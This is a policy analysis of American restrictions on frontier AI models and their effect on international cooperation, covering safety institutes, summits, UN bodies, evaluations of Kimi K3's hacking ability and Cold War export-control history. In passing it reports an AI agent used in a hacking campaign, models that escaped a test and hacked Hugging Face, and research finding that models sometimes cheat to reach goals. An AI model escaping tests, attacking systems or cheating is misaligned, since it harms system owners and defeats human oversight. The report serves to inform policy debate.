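In August, Woodward and Rogoyski made the strongest case that the order would have lasting effects. They argue that frontier models are becoming part of how a country defends its networks, and that a foreign government has now shown it can take the models away.

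In September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had used Anthropic's coding agent against about 30 organisations, and the agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that the best public model in early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as its counterpart 18 months earlier, at about £65 an attempt. Defenders benefit from the same abilities. In July 2025 a Google agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and engineers fixed it before attackers could exploit it.

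Losing a frontier model therefore hurts defenders but may barely affect attackers. Attackers can use open-weight models, whose safeguards anyone can remove, or reach closed models through ordinary commercial accounts. Woodward and Rogoyski expect governments at risk of losing access to hedge, as Europe did when it built the Galileo satellite system alongside America's GPS.

Their own evidence limits how urgent this is. Most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software and default passwords, and they say a pound spent fixing those almost certainly buys more protection today than one spent training a model. They also acknowledge that much of the evidence about attacks comes from a single company's account of how its own product was misused.

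### Which remedies a country can afford

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend several layers of protection rather than a national rival to Anthropic or OpenAI. The costs below are their estimates, except for the cost of a shared regional centre, which comes from applying their price for a large cluster to the EU's planned sites.

| Remedy | Rough cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Access guarantees from Washington | Little money, but possibly political conditions | Washington could break its promise |
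| Domestic data centres that run models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars | The chips are mostly American |
| Adapting open-weight models to national needs | Under $10 million per model | Depends on what foreign developers publish |
| Testing models and training staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Experts may leave for better jobs abroad |
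| A shared regional centre with 100,000 chips | $3 billion to $5 billion | Members must agree on who uses it |
| Training a frontier model | Over $1 billion per run by 2027, plus the data centre | Beyond almost every state |

A middle-sized country could afford the first four. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 chips to run Kimi K3, its large open-weight model. Woodward and Rogoyski's cluster price implies $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, so the chips for one working copy would cost about $2 million to $3 million. A government would need many copies, plus buildings, electricity and engineers, but it would still spend far less than it would need to compete at the frontier. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer uses about 5 megawatts, and a single frontier training cluster uses 25 to 35 times as much.

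The fallback would be weaker for security work. In the joint British and American test in July, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. A weaker model can still sort security alerts and review code, but it may be inadequate against an attacker with a better one.

Open-weight models carry political risks too. Reports in July that Washington might restrict Chinese ones led Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies to publish a defence of open models. Beijing could also stop Chinese developers from publishing future versions. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore want governments to store copies of the weights and regularly practise switching to them. They also advise organisations to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries. A June 2026 memorandum similarly directs US national security agencies to use diverse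 suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

That leaves access guarantees, which are the cheapest remedy and the only one that would keep the best models available. Woodward and Rogoyski want published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies, and remedies if Washington cuts them off. The Commerce Department could grant all of this and still keep its power to act against a real threat. But a guarantee is only as reliable as the government that gives it, and Washington restricted these two models barely a year after rescinding the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights as a burden on innovation. A country that can afford domestic data centres would be wise to build some even with a guarantee.

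### Whether allies cooperated less

Within six weeks of the order, Britain's institute was working with its American counterpart on testing. At Evian the leaders pledged closer coordination on the risks of frontier AI. If the order had damaged coordination among allies, they might instead have withdrawn from joint testing or refused to discuss common rules.

America's allies asked for guaranteed access. G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let allied countries or companies use the most advanced American models, and The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* described the idea as a direct reaction to the order. The scheme would have restored some of the access that the order removed. Before June, organisations in more than 15 countries had been using an earlier version of Mythos to scan their systems, according to AAP's *G7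 debate trusted partners access to cutting-edge US AI*. Woodward and Rogoyski see the episode as confirming Farrell and Newman's theory that coercion drives others to leave a network, but so far allies have mostly asked to regain access.

Some also wanted a say in the rules. Macron said the G7 would create a platform where democracies could define standards for frontier models, and OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed an international forum for testing them. POLITICO's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026) reported that the dispute might revive efforts to govern AI, which had struggled since Trump returned to office. Fear of China helped unite the leaders, so closer cooperation among allies could make agreement with Beijing harder. Arthur Mensch, who heads the French AI company Mistral, worried that American companies could become "unassailable" abroad by owning the standards.

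The results have been modest. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, found no binding outcome from the summit lunch where company leaders made their proposals. In September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked to his counterparts about setting up a safety organisation (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). G7 digital ministers met online on 20 October, and the chair issued a statement on AI security that included a high-level expert group as an option (春夏冬, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, 2026). Allies were still discussing frontier AI together four months after the order, but none of this gives them a vote on future American restrictions.

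Anthropic settled the dispute only with the US government. It promised American officials earlier access to important new models, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and its reports on hostile users before publication. This should leave the United States better informed the next time it considers restricting a model. Allied governments did not get the same rights, although their hospitals and banks may depend on what the United States decides.

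### The case for withholding a model

The order also has a defence that allies might accept. Hacking tools work across borders, so if a jailbreak had opened the full abilities of Mythos to anyone with a subscription, European infrastructure would have been among the targets, and European governments would have wanted someone to turn the model off quickly. A government that waited to negotiate with six other governments could have acted too late. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, thinks the order may have reflected a legitimate cybersecurity concern and objects to calling it a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe.

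This defence fits Anthropic's worldwide shutdown better than it fits the order. Commerce sorted people by nationality, so an American criminal could legally have kept using Fable while a German hospital's security team lost it. A spy who can pose as a German customer can probably also pose as an American one, which weakens any reply from officials that foreign intelligence services hide behind companies in friendly countries.

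A control that allies could share would sort users by risk. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that developers keep access open for allied countries' cyber security agencies, infrastructure operators and cyber incident response teams even when they suspend it for the public. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Allies would also need to see the evidence. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Fable's safeguards only weeks earlier, so its staff were well placed to judge how serious Amazon's finding was before Commerce sent the letter.

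## Safety institutes, summits and the United Nations under a security framing

Britain and the United States announced the first government institutes for testing advanced AI in November 2023, around the time of a summit at Bletchley Park in England. Both called them AI safety institutes, and both dropped "safety" from the names in 2025. The change suggests that governments had stopped treating AI risk as a shared problem.

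The claim that a security framing makes coordination harder is partly true. China is outside the group in which the institutes compare their methods, and in 2026 it founded its own organisation. But China was outside that group before any institute changed its name, and the allied institutes have kept working together under the new names. In the larger forums, attention shifted from safety mainly to investment and access to AI, and less to security.

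### The institutes and their network

Britain renamed its institute days after a summit in Paris in February 2025, as CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* noted. Ministers said the new name, the AI Security Institute (AISI), reflected its work on risks such as AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks, and that the institute would not deal with freedom of speech. The US Commerce Department followed in June with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but its change was at least as much about deregulation as security. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". His department told CAISI to look for security flaws in foreign AI, and also to protect American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

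The institutes formed an international network in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The founders of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) wanted it to start "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety". In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They described this as a "re-focus" on long-term priorities, especially testing methods, and made Britain the coordinator, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025).

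The network's new name mentions neither safety nor security. That suits governments that disagree about regulation, because they can agree on how to run a test without agreeing on what to do about the result. All ten members were still in the network when it met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first joint guidance. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance, which advises independent testers on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and drawing out a model's full capabilities.

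Security concerns limit what the members make public. Canada's institute argued for as much transparency as possible, but would withhold test data on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, along with methods for getting past a model's safeguards. A hostile reader could use all of these, so withholding them would make sense whether the work is called safety or security.

The security framing does not easily explain China's absence from the network. The founders left China out in 2024, when every member still spoke of safety and China had no official national institute to send. China announced a rough equivalent around the time of the Paris summit but has not joined. In July 2026 a Chinese government research academy launched its own initiative in Geneva, inviting organisations worldwide to pool their resources for evaluating AI models. The leading AI powers are now split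 between two efforts to build common testing methods.

### Who signed at the summits

The Bletchley Park meeting began a series of AI summits. Each of the four so far has ended with a declaration.

| Summit | Signatories | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 29 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 11 | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
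| Paris, February 2025 | 61 | Refused | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 90 | Signed | Signed | Signed |

The French hosts had already shifted the summit's focus away from safety before the Americans and British refused to sign. A desire for investment explains this shift better than fear of a rival does. The hosts called the meeting an "action" summit and focused it on innovation, investment, culture and the environment. More than 1,000 people attended, compared with about 100 at Bletchley Park, and France announced over €109 billion of investment commitments. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* criticised the summit for "boosterism".

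Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration for nearly opposite reasons. The Law Gazette quoted a British spokesperson as saying that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". The American government gave no official reason, but CSIS reported that it disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to diversity and the environment.

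Vice President JD Vance came closer to a security argument in his speech when he warned countries that using cheap technology from authoritarian states meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", as the German broadcaster DW reported. But the warning was about whose products to buy. His main complaint about AI rules was that Europeans regulated too much. A year later, the president's science adviser recalled that Vance had wanted to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

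The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as did the rest of the G7, although American officials had spent the year since the Paris summit describing AI as a contest with China. This suggests that a security framing does not make governments unwilling to sign shared texts, since New Delhi should then have gone worse than Paris. The day before the declaration came out, Michael Kratsios told the summit that the US government "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

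Washington could do both because the declaration required nothing of anyone. It called for AI that is "secure, trustworthy and robust" and offered only voluntary initiatives, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Companies separately promised to publish anonymised data on how people use their AI and to test their models better in under-represented languages. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, said people had discussed national security and loss of control urgently in the corridors, but that these risks "didn't make it to the official outcome" (Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*).

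In Paris, Britain had objected to a vague text that avoided hard security questions, but in New Delhi it signed another one. Either the British government had lowered its standards, or it had a reason in Paris that it didn't state. Many commentators suspected at the time that Britain didn't want to side against a new American president.

### A vote at the United Nations

The UN is the one place where the United States explicitly gave rivalry as a reason to oppose a shared body. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual conversation between governments. When the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, the American representative demanded a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the appointments 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against.

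The American representative called both bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate". She said the UN should not try to regulate or stifle technologies that would decide "economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). This overstates the role of the panel, which reviews existing research and publishes a yearly report but has no power to regulate.

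Ukraine, which abstained along with Tunisia, had a narrower security objection. It supported the panel but distrusted the Russian nominee, who it said had close links to Russian institutions and helped manage a state-owned bank. China voted in favour and asked the panel to treat help for developing countries as a core issue. Washington's security framing did not keep its closest partners away. Its European allies also voted in favour, and Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea associated themselves with a statement welcoming the panel.

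The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries (CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026)). The United States attended despite its vote, but sent a White House adviser rather than a minister. She spoke about adoption and economic growth.

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the consultations before the Dialogue, governments ranked capacity-building first, meaning help with computing power, skills and institutions, while most other groups that submitted views, such as researchers and campaigners, put safety first. This split had little to do with Washington or Beijing. According to the panel's report, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China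 about 15%. These figures help explain the governments' preference, since a government with almost no share in the technology is likely to ask for access before limits, however the two leading powers frame AI.

The Dialogue may not last. The General Assembly has provided for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, although the panel's members serve until 2029. Experts who met in July to discuss the summer's events doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific, such as responding to incidents involving open-weight models.

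### The Chinese-led organisation

China has responded to the demand for access with the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more soon joined, and WAICO had 38 founding members by November, when China became the first to ratify the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

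WAICO is supposed to have a council to make decisions and a secretariat to carry them out, both in Shanghai. Its stated priorities are capacity-building, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN. At the opening, President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years (China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026)). The UN secretary-general attended the signing.

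China gave export controls as one of its reasons for wanting different institutions. Its October 2023 initiative on AI governance, which set out many of the principles behind WAICO, opposed "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. At WAICO's launch in July, Xi warned against stretching the idea of national security to put one country's interests above everyone else's. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) interpreted this as a clear criticism of the United States.

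The other members' reasons are less clear. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 countries, which allows a rough test of whether export controls were a reason. None was in the favoured tier of the Diffusion Rule, so all had faced the prospect of a cap on American chips or a near-total ban. But the countries outside that tier also include most of those with weak ties to Washington, such as Russia, Cuba and Iran, which would probably have joined anyway. India, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had also faced the prospect of a cap, and none of them is on the list.

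Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia did join the Shanghai organisation, and all three are subject to the American licence requirement of November 2026. They signed four months before that rule, so it can't be the reason they joined, but it might affect how much they use the organisation.

Membership has not divided countries into two camps. Kazakhstan belongs to both WAICO and Pax Silica, the American supply chain group, and Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the network of testing institutes. Joining has required little of governments so far. Some of the experts at the July discussion dismissed WAICO as more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. Their doubt about commitments is reasonable, but they were wrong to think it had few African participants, since ten of the 29 founders are African. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, raises the possibility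 that members relying on Chinese training and technology may, in the longer term, adopt Chinese standards without deciding to.

### Testing Kimi K3

The joint test of Kimi K3 by Britain's AISI and America's CAISI is the strongest evidence that a security framing can make cooperation easier. Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published their results on 23 July, so governments and companies had them a few days before the weights were due.

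The first of the institutes' two main tests used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and measured how far a model could get in turning each flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of the 24% scored by GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. But Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target, which the leading American models did in about 20 of the 41 cases.

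The second test was the 32-step simulated attack on a company network. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. More worryingly, in one attempt out of ten it completed the whole attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The two most reliable models tested earlier had completed it in six and seven attempts out of ten. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

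These results are preliminary. The simulated network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker. The way Moonshot AI hosted the model also limited which tests the institutes could run, so they based their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability on the first test alone.

Under a security framing, the two institutes had a question that both their governments wanted answered. An American administration that rejects global governance could still support testing whether a Chinese model helps hackers. But the security framing did not create the partnership, since the institutes had jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024, when both still had "safety" in their names.

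OpenAI gave the institutes access to o1 before its public release, so the company could have acted on their findings before then. Kimi K3, by contrast, was already on sale when the institutes tested it. From the published assessment, British and American defenders could learn what to expect, but it records no exchange with Moonshot AI, the company best placed to improve the model's safeguards.

Chatham House used the events of the same week to argue that rivalry directs attention to the wrong question. Washington and Beijing were arguing over who should have which models just as news came out that OpenAI's models had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. Those models ran on American chips in an American data centre, so no restriction on China would have prevented the incident. The criticism applies to the two governments but less to the institutes. Despite having "security" in its name,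 AISI was still studying how AI can go wrong without an adversary. That week it published research showing that every model it tested would sometimes cheat to reach a goal.

### Which safety research rivals can share

A government worried about helping its rival can still do some joint research, because some subjects give away much less than others. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) assesses four research areas by asking whether joint work in each would make the most advanced AI more capable in general, help the rival in particular, reveal other national secrets, or give a hostile partner a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a hidden flaw.

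| Research area | Makes AI more capable | Helps the rival in particular | Reveals other secrets | Allows harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols, such as standards for reporting incidents | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification, such as checking how much compute someone used | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations, such as tests of dangerous abilities | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
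| Infrastructure, such as shared computing clusters | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols rank as the safest area for cooperation because they record what both sides already know. Verification is nearly as safe because it confirms claims about a system instead of improving it. However, inspectors in a data centre might learn how its owner protects it, and a partner could hide a backdoor in a verification tool to fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

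Evaluations are riskier to share because a good test of a dangerous ability often includes tricks for getting a model to perform its best. Asking a model to "think step by step" began as such a trick, and developers now build it into their products. A rival can also learn what to aim for from a test of hacking skill. So the kind of work Britain and the United States did on Kimi K3 is among the hardest to extend to China. Tests for false or biased answers would be much easier to share.

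These ratings are expert judgements, and Bucknall and colleagues did not try to weigh the benefits of each area, so a subject can rank as safe to share because it hardly matters. But their ranking fits what governments have since done, because the incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 belongs in the safest category. Bucknall and colleagues had proposed that countries start by agreeing on what counts as an incident, but the channel's published terms do not define this.

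### Locks for Moscow but not for Islamabad

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) accepts that safer Chinese AI would benefit Americans, but warns that safety methods can also speed up a rival's progress. Developers use human ratings to train a model to behave well, and the same method can train it to repeat Communist Party ideology. A test of a model's hacking ability can also be used to train it to hack.

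One of RAND's examples is research into how models work internally. This research aims to show that a system is safe, but it has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which help developers who are short of computing power. American chip controls make such efficiency gains more valuable to China, which gives Washington another reason not to share research that might contain them. Export controls can therefore reduce scientific cooperation even if nobody in Beijing resents them.

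Sharing safety technology could also encourage a rival to take more risks. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authority. It later refused to share the technology with Pakistan because American officials feared that Pakistan would trust the locks and keep its weapons closer to readiness, which could increase the overall risk. RAND compares this to seatbelts and brakes that encourage someone to drive faster. If the Chinese army had more reliable AI, it might similarly put AI into weapons sooner.

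Taken far enough, this argument would rule out almost any help with safety, including the exchange of procedures that RAND recommends. RAND admits that some non-technical topics could have the same effect. The argument is strongest where a rival is holding back because it doesn't trust its own technology, and much weaker where the rival will go ahead anyway. Moonshot AI, for example, released Kimi K3 with safeguards that did not stop the model from attempting attacks.

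RAND agrees with the reply that China's researchers will discover most of the same methods by themselves, but says that even a few months' lead could matter if AI progress becomes much faster. It recommends that American officials discuss risk management, danger thresholds and incident reporting with China. The Americans might learn something too, it says, since all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting. It also recommends starting these contacts early, because a history of meetings between experts had helped the Americans and Soviets cooperate on the locks, and the lack of one was an obstacle with China and Pakistan.

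### What happened to joint research

American and Chinese scientists have kept up far more contact than their governments have. Researchers from the two countries write more AI papers together than those from any other pair of countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, and it was still first in 2022, the last year with complete data in Bucknall and colleagues' paper. Most American papers on AI safety, however, have no foreign co-author.

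Stanford University's *AI Index Report* (2023) found that joint American and Chinese AI publications roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, but rose by only 2.1% in the last of those years, the slowest growth of the period. The chip controls of October 2022 came later, so they can't have caused the slowdown. The pandemic may have contributed, since it had stopped most travel. So may the United States' decision in May 2020 to bar many Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that it connected with China's military. American investigators had also been looking into scientists' ties to China since 2018.

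The Justice Department and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, ran the two main sets of investigations. The Justice Department's China Initiative prosecuted economic espionage and related offences from November 2018 to February 2022. Several of its cases accused academics of hiding Chinese funding or posts. The NIH separately asked universities about scientists who might not have declared foreign ties.

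*The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science* (2024), by Jia, Roberts and colleagues, studied the effects of the NIH investigations using the publications of more than 113,000 scientists from 2010 to 2021. It compared American scientists who had worked with colleagues in China with those who had worked with colleagues in other countries. After 2018 the first group became less productive relative to the second, especially when the measure accounted for citations. The decline was larger in fields that had relied more on NIH money and on Chinese partners. This is a good comparison because general trends in international science should have affected both groups, but a problem specific to China, such as its long border closure, could still explain part of the result.

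In *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (2023), Aghion and colleagues followed Chinese researchers who had American co-authors before the China Initiative. After it began, these researchers worked less with Americans, and the average quality of their papers and co-authors fell. The most productive researchers lost the most.

Fear seems to have spread well beyond the people under investigation. Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023). Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Scientists with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower.

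None of these studies is about AI safety, and the NIH evidence comes mainly from medicine and biology. They measure the effect of investigating people, not of controlling goods. American export controls generally do not cover research that scientists intend to publish openly, so an American and a Chinese researcher can usually write a paper on AI safety together without a licence. But an investigation or a refused visa affects the researchers even when their work is legal.

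Export controls still sometimes limit research collaboration, mostly because institutions are cautious. After BIS put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019, the engineering society IEEE stopped the company's employees from reviewing papers for its journals. It reversed the decision within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules. Universities also ask researchers to check partners against sanctions lists and research topics against the Commerce Control List. Bucknall and colleagues complain that little of this guidance distinguishes between kinds of AI research, so a cautious university may treat a joint standard for reporting accidents much like a joint test of cyberweapons. Washington could fix this without relaxing its controls on chip sales to China.

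## What earlier technology controls did to cooperation

The United States restricted technology for security reasons long before it restricted AI chips. Five earlier cases help show how such controls affect agreements with a rival and relations with friendly countries: the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc, nuclear controls, encryption, satellite navigation and a ban on NASA's work with China.

Denying technology to a rival has rarely been enough to prevent an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms treaties throughout four decades of technology controls, and the difficulty of checking compliance limited those treaties more than the controls did. The controls more consistently caused resentment among US allies, especially when the United States acted alone. The NASA ban did block cooperation, but it prohibited cooperation directly.

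### CoCom and the arms treaties

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) operated from 1950 to 1994. Its members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan, who met in Paris to agree on what to keep from the Soviet bloc. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* describes three lists: weapons, nuclear items, and industrial goods with military uses, such as computers and jet engines. CoCom was not based on a treaty, and its decisions had to be unanimous.

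During those years the superpowers banned nuclear tests above ground (1963), limited long-range missiles (1972 and 1979), abolished a whole class of shorter-range missiles (1987) and agreed to cut their largest weapons (1991). The technology controls didn't make agreement impossible, though they might have made it harder. If they did, the treaties should have come when the controls were loose. The 1970s fit this pattern. CoCom's members approved $214 million of exceptions to the controls in 1977, up from $11 million ten years earlier.

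Export controls did not stop President Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev from signing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States had pressed its allies to restrict exports of even common personal computers. In 1987, American investigators found that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviets milling machines that helped make their submarines quieter, as *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) recounts.

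In January 1975 the Soviet Union rejected a trade agreement because Congress had made normal trade terms depend on freedom to emigrate, but it continued the nuclear talks that led to the 1979 treaty. Similarly, China condemned the American rule on remote access in November 2026, but Xi still met Trump three days after BIS issued it.

There is little sign that relaxing the controls led to Soviet restraint either. Some State Department officials wanted to ease them as an incentive for arms control, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, but other CoCom members refused to let the committee be used as a political instrument. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, found in *Technology and East-West Trade* (1983) that trade leverage usually works only under very limited conditions and had proved weak against the Soviet Union.

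This case is less reassuring when applied to AI. Soviet and American negotiators could count missiles without discussing who was allowed to buy computers. Under a treaty on AI training, inspectors would count the same chips that Washington withholds, so it would be much harder to negotiate the treaty without also discussing export controls.

### Why inspections decided so much

A state that agrees to limit its weapons has to let others check that it has done so, and inspectors who can catch cheating may also discover the state's military weaknesses. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this trade-off between transparency and security is the main obstacle to arms control.

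In their model, one state promises not to arm and another watches it. If the first state cheats, its secret programme succeeds in a given period with probability λ. If the programme hasn't yet succeeded, the watcher detects it with probability τ. Success also becomes visible, so either event ends the deal, and the cheat loses the reward for complying, which is at most *S*. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the promise can hold if

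[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*,

where *G* is the gain from having the new weapons and *k* is what the attempt costs.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ is 0.1, *G* is 10, *k* is 0.2 and *S* is 2. Cheating is then worth 0.8 on average, and the watcher has to detect at least one in three of the attempts that haven't yet succeeded. If spies and satellites can detect that many, the two states can sign without inspections. If they can detect only one in ten, the deal needs inspectors, and it will fail if the inspectors would learn too much about the inspected state's other defences.

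The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 fit the first situation. Battleships were huge and took years to build, so spies could count them and nobody needed inspectors. Similarly, the United States and the Soviet Union limited long-range missiles in 1972, after satellites had become good enough to monitor them. The governments that signed the naval treaties never agreed to limit armies or aircraft. Britain refused the necessary inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war supplies had fallen.

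The INF Treaty needed inspectors because the missiles it banned were small and mobile. American officials first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. They later proposed access to a single production site, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Gorbachev's wider change of policy also helps explain the treaty, but the inspection problem delayed agreement until the last stages of the talks.

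Export controls could worsen the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe, though their account doesn't treat controls as an obstacle. An American inspector in a Chinese data centre would see which chips it used and might guess who had supplied them. If China expected that information to reach BIS, it would have another reason to keep inspectors out. Similarly, Iraq obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces in the 1990s because he feared a coup, though American officials thought he was hiding weapons. The CIA had reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with plotters.

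Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, extend the argument to 24 military technologies. They ask whether outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armies and businesses use it. Arms control is hardest when a technology looks the same in both uses and is widely used, because inspectors then have to see a great deal and every visit exposes other secrets. Satellites fit this description by the late 1970s. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. During the talks, the Soviets repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle, which could approach a satellite to repair or disable it.

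Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the same "dead zone" and expect attempts to control it to face insurmountable obstacles. Their forecast is about limits on military AI, whereas a cap on the size of training runs would apply to military and civilian developers alike, so inspectors wouldn't have to tell them apart. Inspectors would still have to enter buildings that hold commercial and military secrets, which is the other half of the problem. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate how they use such technologies rather than who has them, which is roughly what the 2024 statement on human control over nuclear weapons does.

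### The pipeline dispute

CoCom's members argued from the beginning. Mastanduno (1990), in *CoCom and American Export Control Policy*, calls East–West trade one of the most divisive issues in the Atlantic alliance. At first, aid gave the United States leverage. In 1949, its economic and military aid to Western Europe was worth $6.3 billion, while Western Europe's trade with the East was worth $1.8 billion. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. Under American law, countries that sold forbidden goods could lose their aid, but the United States never cut off aid for this reason.

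The worst quarrel was over a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. After Poland's government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan ordered American companies to stop working on the project. In June 1982 he extended the order to their foreign subsidiaries and to foreign firms that used American technology under licence. Governments and firms in Britain, France, Italy and West Germany defied him, and his administration penalised several of the firms.

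Margaret Thatcher, probably Reagan's closest ally, said publicly that she had been "deeply wounded by a friend". According to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *The Polish crisis of 1981-82*, she objected to the United States imposing its law on British firms and forcing them to break existing contracts. In January she had in effect offered a tougher European line on Poland if Washington dropped the sanctions that applied outside the United States. Europeans also thought the policy hypocritical, because Reagan had lifted an embargo on American grain sales to the Soviet Union. Dutch ministers could make a similar complaint today about American sales of Nvidia chips.

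Reagan lifted the sanctions in November 1982 after the allies agreed to study energy, credit and high-technology controls together. In *Reagan letter to Thatcher*, Reagan (1982) expected the resulting policies to have "a more substantial impact" on Soviet behaviour than the American measures had. OTA was less sure that the studies would lead to anything, and thought the dispute might have been a political windfall for Moscow.

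CoCom outlasted the dispute by twelve years, and Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* treats it as a case of effective cooperation. ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America* attributes American influence over the allies partly to their trust in American security guarantees. Each member also had a vote in CoCom, while the allies had no say in the pipeline order. The MATCH Act is closer to the pipeline order than to CoCom, although it would give allied governments several months to negotiate first.

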